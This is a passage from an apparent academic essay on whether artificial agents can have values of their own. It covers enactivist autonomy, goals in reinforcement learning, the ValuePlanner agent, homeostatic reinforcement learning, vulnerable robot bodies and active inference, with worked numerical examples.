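People don't choose their basic drives either. Natural selection supplied hunger because ancestors who felt it left more descendants. If a value that came from outside couldn't be an agent's own, neither human hunger nor the input in Parisi's robot would qualify.

The best reply is that the argument concerns how a system works now. Froese and Ziemke say that biologists can apply Maturana and Varela's definition to a particular thing without knowing where that thing came from. Di Paolo and colleagues likewise describe a system that can only follow the laws in its design as one whose identity a designer has fully specified and which can't regenerate itself by its own actions. The argument depends on the second condition. A person's hunger is their own because it helps keep their body in existence, whatever produced the hunger.

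If a laboratory built an exact copy of an evolved bacterium, molecule by molecule, the two would be equally autonomous by this definition as soon as the copy was running. The copy's attraction to sugar would be as much its own as the original's. The designers would have supplied both the attraction and a body for which sugar is good.

Froese and Ziemke are not entirely consistent about this. When they discuss engineering, they demand that the designer only create conditions in which an agent can form itself, without influencing the agent directly. They therefore doubt that explicit design or artificial evolution could meet the first requirement. Their demand may be right as practical advice, since nobody knows how to assemble a living cell by hand. But as a condition for having concerns, it would rule out the copied bacterium solely because of its origin, and the objection about human hunger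 would apply again.

The origin objection therefore refutes the claim that supplied values can never be an agent's own. It doesn't show that the laundry robot's values are its own, because the robot's continued existence doesn't depend on folding shirts.

### Goals that come from learning

Some philosophers give history the opposite role, as the source of a system's goals. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) starts from the idea that a history of selection or learning can set a standard for what a thing does. A heart can pump well or badly because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. A glacier has no such history, so it can't affect its surroundings well or badly. Having a function isn't enough for having a goal, though, since a heart has a function but isn't an agent.

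Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that action requires learning. In one example, a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty and learns to peck whenever it sees red pellets. Its visual state now causes the pecking because that state coincided with the presence of pellets during learning. A thermostat does not meet this requirement because its maker fixed the connection between temperature and heating.

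Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, passes because it learned to respond selectively to its inputs, but Butlin doesn't think it pursues anything. After each picture in training, AlexNet received the correct label, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner never receives the correct answer, and its actions change what it encounters. In a video game, for instance, it can learn to make a move that earns no points itself, because the move leads to a position where points are available. Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental* and concludes that reinforcement learners are agents with goals, while systems like AlexNet are not.

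Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

This weakens the second premise. In Parisi's robot, as Froese and Ziemke describe it, the hunger and thirst inputs are extra terms in a calculation. The comparison with a thermostat leaves out that a reward in reinforcement learning also determines which calculation the system ends up with, because the system keeps ways of acting based on what they led to.

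But having goals in this sense doesn't amount to concern. If the robot in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charging dock, it learns to approach the dock. If the reward is −1, it learns to stay away when it can. In both cases its behaviour is instrumental and its goal is learned from experience. Neither robot is better off than the other, except as measured by the reward that someone chose. Butlin doesn't claim otherwise, and he explicitly sets aside theories of agency that are specific to biology. He explains why a goal can belong to the system that learned it, while Froese and Ziemke want to know why failure would be bad for that system.

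*Functionalism* challenges them more directly. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. A functionalist would say that an agent cares about something if the right kind of state guides its attention, survives distraction, competes with its other aims and shapes what it learns. Parisi's robot would then fall short because its two inputs play such a small part in what it does. Renaming the inputs proves nothing on this view, because a state is hunger if it plays the right role, whatever it is called.

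The functionalist can add that a human brain is also a complicated path from senses to muscles. If that complexity can't produce concern in a robot, it is unclear why it should in a person. Froese and Ziemke would answer that a person's brain belongs to a living body with something at stake. That answer is their third premise, so the second premise gives a functionalist no separate reason to change their mind.

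It is also difficult to say where the system begins and ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues (2025) argue from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning that whether a thermostat or a robot has agency depends on the frame of reference. This supports the first premise, since an observer who sees a goal may have supplied part of it by choosing the frame, but it also creates a problem for the third. Froese and Ziemke require a system to generate its own identity only "at some level of description", and they apply this to a robot that would run on food it gathered for the microbes in its fuel cells. The robot wouldn't produce itself, but the cycle of foraging and feeding might, because each half would keep the other going. They admit that nobody yet knows how to identify a self-maintaining system in such an abstract form, so people can disagree about whether a given robot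 is part of one.

### Survival as one goal among others

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject the biological starting point. They agree that motivation requires ranking situations as better or worse, and that manipulating symbols can't produce such a ranking by itself. The ranking has to come from *grounding*, which consistently connects symbols to things outside them. But in their view, grounding doesn't require a body. Survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a complicated world, and a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could serve the same purpose.

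One example is a language model that works on the internet with files, tools and a cooperative human helper. The helper asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as repairing code, then compares what each method earns and expands the best ones.

For Jonas, survival is what allows an organism to have any goals at all, rather than one goal among others. The online agent, by contrast, will continue to exist even if it earns nothing. Ma and Narayanan even assume that it has abundant computing power and energy, so it has no running costs to cover.

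Suppose instead that the agent had to rent its own server and would shut down when the money ran out. It would then have something to lose, and it could notice its balance falling and act in time. Froese and Ziemke would probably compare the rent to the line across the table, because it is a rule that someone imposed. The server's owner could waive the rent tomorrow and the agent would run just as well, whereas nobody can waive a cell's need for sugar. But the example makes their position look less natural, because many human needs also depend on other people's rules, and an eviction matters to a tenant even if the landlord could have cancelled it.

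The two sides differ more in what they discuss than in what they claim. Ma and Narayanan define intelligence by motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They state that an "uncaring computer algorithm" could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Their argument therefore supports the claim that supplied goals are enough for capable behaviour, which Froese and Ziemke don't need to deny. Froese and Ziemke also don't insist on a biological body. Varela deliberately extended the definition of autonomy beyond chemistry, and they leave open whether metabolism is the only way to be precarious.

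### Values that oppose survival

If all value comes from a system's effort to keep itself going, values that work against survival are hard to explain. A hunger striker refuses food for a political cause, and the refusal matters greatly to the striker even though it moves the body toward the viability boundary. People also care about many things, such as chess, that have little bearing on their survival.

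Enactive writers can reply that a person is more than one self-maintaining system. Froese and Ziemke mention the nervous system, the immune system and even social systems as candidates, and Di Paolo and colleagues write of the "identity or identities" that an organism sustains. Other work by Di Paolo treats habits similarly. A habit makes its own repetition more likely and fades without practice. On this account, the hunger striker protects one identity, as a committed activist among other activists, at the expense of another, the living body.

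This explains the conflict, but it makes the theory less strict. If a habit or a political movement can be precarious enough to generate norms, a machine might not need anything like a metabolism to have norms. A robot's routines could sustain one another as habits do, provided they would disappear without practice. The theory then needs a way to distinguish self-sustaining patterns that have concerns from those that merely persist. A drug habit, for example, also reinforces itself, but few addicts would say its norms are the ones they care about most.

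The objection leaves the third premise plausible for the simplest values of the simplest organisms, such as a bacterium's attraction to sugar. To defend the premise for human values, its supporters need to explain how one identity develops from another, which they have only begun to do.

### A household agent with seven values

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour and whether the criteria are its own. Both questions make these disputes easier to apply to a particular machine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a good test in *Bridging Values and Behavior*. They built ValuePlanner, an agent that receives no instructions and decides for itself what to do in a simulated home. They call the basis of its decisions an "intrinsic value system".

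Zhang and colleagues adapted the system's seven dimensions from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz that sorts human values into ten types. They kept hedonism, stimulation and achievement. They dropped power, tradition and universalism, which they thought did not naturally apply to one agent alone at home. They split security into bodily and environmental security, merged benevolence and conformity into "stewardship", and replaced self-direction with "enrichment", the satisfaction of doing everyday activities well.

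Each agent has a persona, a fixed list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that sets how much each dimension counts. The agent aims to maximise its total value gain over a series of actions:

$$\Delta V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{w}^{\top} \Delta \mathbf{V}_t$$

$\Delta \mathbf{V}_t$ lists how much the action at step $t$ adds on each of the seven dimensions. The gain for that step is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by its weight.

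Suppose tidying the living room adds 2 to stewardship and 1 to environmental security, while playing a game adds 3 to hedonism. The two personas below weight these dimensions differently.

| Persona | Weights for stewardship, environmental security, hedonism | Gain from tidying | Gain from the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Hedonist | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

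A language model proposes a series of subgoals, and a critic, also a language model, checks whether a different plan would gain more. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions. After each completed subgoal, the agent looks at the new situation and revises the rest of the plan.

In tests with five personas and two starting conditions, ValuePlanner reached an average value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four other methods. It also used a wider range of actions. An agent with an achiever's weights slept first if it started exhausted. People who watched the agents could guess the order of the agents' values better than chance. A separate language model assigned the scores, although its judgements correlated strongly with those of human raters.

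ValuePlanner does fairly well on Rafiee and Sutton's first question. They say language models can't evaluate their own outputs without outside signals. ValuePlanner's critic evaluates plans before the agent acts, and four rounds of criticism raised the average gain from 12.4 to 17.1. The critic and the scorer are both language models and may share some mistakes, but the improvement is large. The critic's standard, which consists of the seven definitions and the weights, does come from outside.

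The agent's values do not arise from its own organisation. Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions, wrote the definitions and set the weights, and nothing the agent experiences can alter them. The agent does generate its own subgoals, unlike a robot that waits for orders. But "intrinsic" here means only that the values are inside the agent and that no user has to give it a task.

The main reason for this answer is that, by the formula, nothing is good or bad for the agent apart from its weights. If its weight for bodily security were zero, a meal would gain nothing on that dimension, however low its internal reading for fullness fell. The readings for energy and fullness may look like bodily needs, but a person who decides that food doesn't matter will still starve. Someone could also replace the steward's weights with the hedonist's overnight. The agent would play games the next morning,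 and by the formula neither set of weights would be better or worse for it. The fact that the weights are fixed matters less, since people can't easily change their need for food either.

A functionalist might be more willing to count the values as the agent's own, because the weights organise everything the agent does over a long period and determine how it resolves conflicts between its aims. ValuePlanner revises its plans, but it doesn't learn from value gains which kinds of action to favour in future, so it seems to lack goals in Butlin's sense, although a far simpler game-playing program has them.

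Froese and Ziemke argue that more dimensions or better weights wouldn't help, because the agent has no existence of its own to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggest that it might have to preserve its battery charge, the condition of its hardware, or the skills it has learned.

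## Values from bodily need

A robot can't learn what is good or bad from survival alone, as Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) explain in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Survival seems a natural goal if things matter only to an agent whose existence is at stake, but it provides only two values, one for being alive and one for being dead. All the robot's past experience happened while it was alive, so it all has the same value, as in a corridor where no cell earns a reward. The value changes only when the robot dies, which is too late for it to learn from the difference.

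Evolution can work with a goal that has only two values, survival and death, because it has many agents. Some die and the rest reproduce, so the dead ones don't need to learn anything. A single agent needs warning signs before death, and Potapov and colleagues regard pain and pleasure as such signs. Pain signals that an animal is getting closer to death, and pleasure that it is moving away. Both can mislead, since a person may have to bear a painful operation or refuse a pleasant drug to stay alive. Potapov and colleagues also write that an agent with such signals is "motivated not to survive, but to maximize the given value function".

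### Reward as relief from a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn such warning signs into a reward function. They start from *homeostasis*, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within narrow limits. Each condition is a variable with an ideal level, its *set point*. The *drive*, a term from the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation, is the distance between the body's present state and its set points:

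$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and the exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal has one variable, energy, with a set point of 100. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive is the squared distance between its energy and 100. The table shows the reward for a meal that adds 20 units.

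| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 2,800 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 400 | −400 |

The can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 for each can, no matter how many it already has. For this animal, the reward for the same meal can be large, zero or negative. The animal also avoids risk. At an energy level of 60, a guaranteed meal of 20 units gives a reward of 1,200. A coin toss between 40 units and nothing gives the same amount of food on average, but an average reward of 800.

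Needs can also interfere with one another. Suppose the hungry animal is also thirsty, with its water level 40 units below the set point. The drive is now about 2,263 and the meal lowers it to about 1,649, so the reward is about 614 instead of 1,200. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar competition in real animals. For example, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

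### Staying healthy and staying alive

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent which maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. Adding up the rewards of an agent that keeps going shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}D_t$$

The agent can't change $D_0$, its drive at the start, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. If $\gamma$ is 1, the factor $(1-\gamma)$ is zero and the later drives drop out of the total. An agent that starved for a month and then ate until it recovered would get the same total as one that had eaten regularly.

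This reward closely resembles the potential-based bonuses of Ng, Harada and Russell. Their form would make it $D_t - \gamma D_{t+1}$, which would total $D_0$ whatever the agent did. The agent has something to learn only because this reward omits the $\gamma$.

The formula doesn't penalise sudden death in a well-fed agent. An agent at its set point starts with a drive of zero, so its total can't rise above zero however well it lives. If it falls down the stairs and the run ends at once, its total is also zero. Starving does lower the total, because the agent's drive rises until the end. A designer can add a penalty for dying, much as Amin and colleagues penalised failed attempts at folding, but then the agent's reason to survive comes from the penalty rather than its needs.

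The theory handles slow dangers better. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that knew nothing at first and could raise or lower its single variable by one unit per step. It started 30 units from the set point and never went more than 40 units away in a million steps. The agent moved at random at first, and the chance of moving outward ten times in a row was less than one in a thousand. It usually turned back early, and by the time it returned to a state, it had learned that moving outward from there was punishing. It could therefore avoid a lethal state without ever visiting one. This result depends on small steps and a drive that rises gradually, so it applies to hunger but not to falling down a staircase.

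### What the theory explains in animals

Hull's original theory did not easily explain why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learns the same response, because heating itself at the cue brings its temperature closer to the set point over the following hours.

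*Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, an October 2025 preprint, accepts this account of anticipation but argues that existing versions of the theory have no mechanism for adjusting gradually from trial to trial.

Hull also had difficulty explaining why food injected into a vein isn't rewarding, although it relieves the need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate, before digestion, how much a mouthful will relieve the need. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a key for water. They pecked eagerly until they had had enough if the water came by mouth, but never took up pecking if it went directly into the stomach. The same idea explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like a source of energy but provides none.

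Some evidence from the brain also supports the theory. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites the dopamine neurons involved in learning from reward, while leptin and insulin inhibit them. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, single out a 2022 experiment by Grove and colleagues in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* extends the theory to the appetite for salt.

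A reviewer for eLife, which published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin respond by adding a constant $T$ to the reward for very tasty food. A simulated agent with this bonus keeps eating past its set point, as people do. But $T$ doesn't come from any need, so the theory can accommodate overeating but not explain it. Their prediction about portion size is a fairer test. For the animal at level 60, a meal of 40 units is worth 1,600 and a meal of 80 units is worth nothing, because the larger meal leaves the animal as far above its set point as it was below. Rival models in which reward grows in proportion to the meal predict that the larger one is worth twice as much.

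### Simulated foragers

Researchers have since combined the theory with large neural networks. Yoshida (2018) trained agents to eat food and avoid poison using a single internal reward. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several rewards based on bodily state and found that rewarding a reduction in drive worked best.

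The most detailed example is a simulated four-legged animal in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024). It has eight motorised joints and senses its posture, the distance to red and blue food, and its levels of two invented nutrients. Both nutrients have a set point of 0 and run down slowly. A ball of food raises one of them by 0.1, enough for about 33 seconds, and the animal dies if either level leaves the range from −1 to 1. The main reward is 100 times the decrease in squared distance from the set points. No term rewards walking, but the animal has to move to reach food.

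Yoshida and colleagues wanted to know whether such an animal eats like a real one over long periods. Biologists test this by offering an animal only unbalanced food. Suppose an animal needs 100 units each of red and blue nutrient, but its only food contains three times as much blue as red. Three compromises are common in nature:

| Compromise | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close to the target as possible | 40 | 120 |
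| Overshoot one nutrient by as much as the other falls short | 50 | 150 |
| Satisfy one nutrient and ignore the other | 33 | 100 |

The simulated animals reproduced all three patterns with the same reward function, differing only in metabolism. For instance, the second pattern appeared when a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a lack of the other. The first pattern is close to what a squared distance implies by itself, so it is weak evidence that the simulated animals resemble real ones. The other two are more interesting because they show that changes in a body can change what an agent pursues even when its reward function stays the same.

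To make training easier, Yoshida and colleagues added two small penalties to the animal's need-based reward, one for tilting away from an upright posture and one for strong motor torques. Both resemble terms in the hand-written walking reward of Rudin and colleagues.

Later studies have tried to make the agents more adaptable. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave an agent three places to look for food, only one of which had any. Every step used 0.05 units of energy, a meal added 0.12, and the agent died when its energy strayed a full unit from the set point, so it could last about 20 steps without food. The food moved about once every 100 steps. An agent that sensed only its energy level survived only while the food stayed in one place. An agent that also had a memory and a record of its last action learned to search again whenever its meals stopped,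 and lived far longer. It could work out from its energy readings whether its last choice had led to food. An agent that received the reward as an input learned even faster.

*Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots*, a preprint from May 2025, describes an agent modelled on a desert lizard. The agent balances temperature, energy, water, security and mating, and did so more efficiently and stably than a version that could not sense its internal state. The researchers also built a cautious agent by giving security priority over its other needs. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin report that the approach has also worked on a physical robot.

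These agents use one rule to balance several needs. A household robot would also have to balance charging, cooling its motors and finishing the laundry. But the agents' needs are still only variables in a program. The four-legged animal's nutrient levels affect its reward and can end its run, but the simulation doesn't weaken its legs as it starves.

### Bodies that can be damaged

In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed that robots should have bodies that can be harmed. They suggested using soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. A soft skin full of sensors can stretch, tear and register the damage, while a rigid metal shell protects a robot from most of what happens to it and gives it little information. Man and Damasio hoped that having to maintain such a body would give a machine motivation and a way to evaluate its actions that resembled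 feeling.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines a body as vulnerable when its condition affects the agent's ability to look after that condition, so an agent in poor shape finds it harder to recover. For example, a robot with a weak battery might crawl toward its charger so slowly that the battery runs out on the way. Unlike a low number on a gauge, the low charge interferes with everything the robot does, whatever its reward function contains.

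In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues (2025) develop the idea into a formal framework. They take two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. *Being-in-the-world* means that the agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the environment's state, so events in the world can change them. Standard reinforcement learning allows this only through the reward that updates the policy. *Being-towards-death* means that some states are terminal (no action leads out of them) and that the agent drifts toward them unless it spends energy to stay away.

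They use these conditions to define several further terms. An agent has *integrity* as long as it can avoid the terminal states, and its *health* is its chance of keeping that integrity over some period. It is *sensitive* to a part of the world that can alter its sensors, motors or policy, and *vulnerable* to the extent that such changes make death more likely. The definitions could guide simulations in which a program blurs an agent's vision when its energy is low, weakens its joints with use, or corrupts its memory unless the agent does maintenance.

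Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that sensitivity is also an advantage. A child whom the world can easily change is easy to harm, but the same openness lets the child learn. An agent protected from all damage would also miss much useful change. This explains why some vulnerability may come with adaptability, but it doesn't show that making a robot vulnerable would make it adaptable. A camera that clouds over when the battery is low handicaps the robot unless something else improves as a result.

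### Whether mortality leads to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that mortal agents may come to care for others. An agent that has to keep itself going will learn a model of its own body, which it can reuse to understand other bodies with similar needs. Agents can often do better by pooling resources. And because every agent dies, it can extend its striving beyond its own death only by trying to preserve others too.

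The last step is circular. Striving to survive does not by itself give an agent a reason to count another agent's survival as its own. Knowing what another body needs doesn't either, since a torturer can use that knowledge to cause pain. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that one agent may gain control by forcing another to serve it. They describe their work as a proposed research programme and report no experiments.

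Yoshida and Man's simulations come closer to a test. In the simplest one, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent can reach food and its partner can't. At each step, the first agent either eats or passes the food across. Eating keeps its own energy high, so passing food never helps it. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent:

| What the agent had | Did it learn to keep its partner fed? |
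|---|---|
| Only its own need | No |
| Its own need and a view of its partner's energy level | No |
| Its own need plus half of its partner's | Yes, by passing food often and indiscriminately |
| Its own need plus half of its partner's, and a view of its partner's energy level | Yes, more often when the partner was hungry |

So seeing the partner's need had no effect until that need became part of the agent's own drive. In another experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned to do this by observing how its own energy affected its expression. Agents that only inferred the need kept themselves and their partners alive for about 350 steps, while those that also added it to their drive did so for 2,100 to 2,800 steps.

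Unsurprisingly, an agent doesn't share when sharing never benefits it. A third environment better tests whether shared vulnerability leads to care. Both agents moved around in a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it, so each had something to gain from a living partner. Helping still appeared only when Yoshida and Man linked the two agents' drives.

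That result counts against the hope that care will emerge by itself, but not decisively. An agent had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, while a discount factor of 0.99 made rewards more than a few hundred steps away almost worthless. A higher discount factor might have made helping worthwhile, but the helper would still have kept its partner alive only because it might need the partner later. The agents that reliably helped did so because their designers had included half of another agent's need in their reward.

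### Preferences as expectations

*Active inference* produces similar behaviour without a reward. It comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, which holds that a living thing keeps itself in the kinds of states it expects to be in. Here, to expect a state is to give it a high probability. A model of a human body, which is usually near 37 degrees, gives 30 degrees a very low probability. The *surprise* of a state $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the state is improbable. A chilled person can reduce surprise by putting on a coat, which returns their temperature to the expected range. Calculating surprise exactly would require considering every possible cause of the sensory input, so the theory instead uses *free energy*, a quantity that an organism can compute and that is never lower than the surprise.

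Keramati and Gutkin point out that drive and surprise can be the same thing. If the probability of a bodily state is proportional to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the drive, then the least surprising state is the set point. Yoshida and Man used this in the food-sharing game. They gave high energy a probability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Homeostatic reinforcement learning differs from the free energy account in that it needs a reward to learn from. *Interoceptive machine framework* adds that active inference aims to reduce expected free energy, whereas the homeostatic approach explicitly regulates the body's internal resources.

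To choose a course of action $\pi$, an active inference agent compares *expected free energy*, which has two parts:

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde{p}(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}]$$

The first expectation is the *instrumental value*, which is high when the agent is likely to observe what it prefers. The probabilities $\tilde{p}$ encode these preferences. The second is the *epistemic value*, which is how much the agent expects to learn. The agent picks the action with the lowest $G$.

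Suppose a robot can go to a familiar charging dock that works 80% of the time or an unfamiliar one that works 60% of the time. On the way to the unfamiliar dock, it would also learn which of two equally likely floor plans the building has, an information gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

| Probability that the robot's preferences give to being charged | $G$ for the familiar dock | $G$ for the unfamiliar dock |
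|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.999 | 1.38 | 2.07 |

The robot explores when the preference is milder (0.9) and avoids risk when it is stronger (0.999). Exploration doesn't require a separate bonus for curiosity, but someone still has to choose the strength of the preference.

Tschantz and colleagues applied the method to a simulated bacterium in 2020. Real bacteria swim toward food by alternating between *runs* in a straight line and *tumbles* that turn them in a new direction. The simulated bacterium preferred to sense a rising concentration of food. It tumbled when a run seemed unlikely to lead to more food, and in doing so it learned what tumbling did. It ran once it had no more to learn from tumbling and a run seemed likely to lead to more food.

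### Whether active inference can describe autonomy

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue in *The Problem of Meaning* that this bacterium shows that active inference could give the enactive approach the mathematics it lacks. Froese made the 2009 argument with Ziemke, but here he and his colleagues look for an easier route than building a machine that produces its own body. They turn to habits that sustain one another. A robot with such habits would have *sensorimotor autonomy* and could rate situations by whether they helped to keep those habits going.

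The free-energy principle applies so broadly that Kiverstein and colleagues first distinguish two kinds of active inference. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually start to swing together, and a mathematician can describe each as reducing free energy by predicting the other. They call this *mere* active inference, because a pendulum can't act to change its situation. *Adaptive* active inference requires an agent to choose among actions by their expected free energy. The simulated bacterium does this. It also uses changes in free energy as a sign of how well it is doing, which they regard as a form of adaptivity.

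Kiverstein and colleagues describe self-maintenance using the *Markov blanket*, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. If process A's effects on the world keep process B in the states B needs, and B does the same for A, then each keeps the other going, as the parts of an autonomous system are supposed to. They present this argument informally and leave the formal models to later work.

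Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object that living things don't keep returning to the same set of states. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a person who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't go back to the earlier way of moving. What an organism does next depends on the changes it has been through, but a system that always settles back into its usual states loses the effects of its history. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances exploration against familiar rewards will keep moving between patterns without settling permanently into any of them. Such an agent can be changed by what it has learned.

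Miguel Aguilera and colleagues worked through the mathematics for simple linear systems and found that the principle applies only under restrictive assumptions. One assumption is that the agent and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. But an agent is supposed to regulate this relationship in a way that its surroundings don't, as when a bacterium changes how it swims to find sugar. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that real systems can break the assumptions for a while and still satisfy them on average. They call it a "literalist fallacy" to expect every property of a model to exist in the thing modelled.

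This answer defends the models but may limit what they can explain. A map of average rainfall can be accurate, but it is of little use for explaining storms because it doesn't show any particular one. Similarly, if an organism adapts precisely when it breaks the models' assumptions, a model that is right on average may leave out what enactivists most want to explain. The reply to Di Paolo and colleagues is stronger, since learning clearly does change active inference agents, though nobody has yet shown that this is the kind of transformation these critics have in mind.

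Kiverstein and colleagues also raise two doubts about their own example. The simulated bacterium has no material body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings, so it may model autonomy without being autonomous. And Froese, in earlier work with Shigeru Taguchi, argued that meaning can't affect behaviour in a fully deterministic simulation. If the program's rules already fix every tumble, the bacterium's concerns can't change what it does. This second doubt is too broad if it rests on determinism alone, because it would also deny concerns to people if physics turned out to be deterministic. The first is harder to dismiss, because a simulated bacterium that swims away from the sugar registers a less preferred reading but doesn't starve.

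### Who chose the set points

Researchers disagree about whether to call motivation from simulated needs intrinsic or extrinsic. Yoshida and Man call homeostasis an intrinsic motivation of all living creatures, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin see an advantage in rewards that don't come from outside the agent's body. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* instead describes homeostasis as a general extrinsic motivation. The disagreement arises because the reward is computed from the body's variables, but a person chose those variables and decided which levels are good.

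Yoshida and colleagues' four-legged animal has a set point of 0 for each nutrient. If they had chosen 0.5, the animal would have learned to stay at 0.5 instead. The simulated bacterium would have swum away from sugar if its programmers had reversed its preference. Froese and Ziemke's complaint about the line across the table applies to both, since the set point or preference matters to the agent only because someone programmed it in. *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* (2024), which aims for benefits to emerge without design, acknowledges the difficulty and describes letting the agent establish what is advantageous as perhaps the most delicate part of the set-up.

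An outside origin doesn't disqualify these set points, any more than it disqualifies human hunger. The consequences of a wrong set point matter more. Keramati and Gutkin describe set points and exponents as parameters that evolution adjusts. They also discuss the view that an animal has no stored set point for its weight, only a balance between processes that push it up and down. An observer can summarise that balance as a set point without changing the mathematics. The set point then describes how the parts of the body work together, whereas in the simulated animal it is a stored number that could be changed without affecting how the rest of the body works.

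### When the breakdown is real

Physical robots already have sensors for battery charge, motor temperature, wear and damage, but at present these conditions mostly trigger fixed responses. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a plan to let them influence how a robot learns and decides. Lee Sungwoo, the first author, also wants to study how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning.

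A limit set by real damage is less arbitrary than one set in code. Suppose the insulation in a laundry robot's elbow motor melts at 150 degrees. An engineer chose the motor, but no one can raise the limit to 300 degrees by editing code, whereas Yoshida and colleagues could move the simulated animal's limit from −1 to −2 that way. The robot also can't escape the limit by tampering with its thermometer, because a false reading would reduce its drive to zero while the insulation kept melting.

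A physical limit doesn't by itself give a robot a reason to respect it. A robot rewarded only for folding shirts could burn out its elbow without ever learning to let it cool. Someone has to connect the elbow's temperature to the robot's drive, and could connect it backwards, so that the robot sought heat and rated its own destruction as a success. A vulnerable body can help, because a robot whose elbow weakens as it heats up folds fewer shirts and may learn to rest. The elbow then matters to the robot as a means of folding shirts, which still matter only because of the reward.

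It is also unclear what dies when a robot breaks. Christov-Moore and colleagues define a terminal state as one that an agent can't leave. If the owner can load a copy of the robot's network into a new body, a burnt-out elbow costs the owner money but isn't a terminal state. Whether the robot is mortal then depends on whether the owner keeps backups.

Natural selection ties animals' drives to the limits of their bodies, much as selection kept the inherited ratings of Ackley and Littman's creatures useful. Robots could acquire a similar connection if their set points varied and only the designs that kept working were copied. A single robot can't learn the right set point by itself because, as Potapov and colleagues argued, the breakdown that would reveal the error comes too late. After many generations, the surviving robots would have set points that fitted their bodies and that nobody had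 written. They would still need a factory to make their parts, so Froese and Ziemke would deny that they met the first requirement for having concerns. A functionalist would ask why the factory matters, since a person with a pacemaker also depends on one.

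## Motivation without a task: curiosity and empowerment

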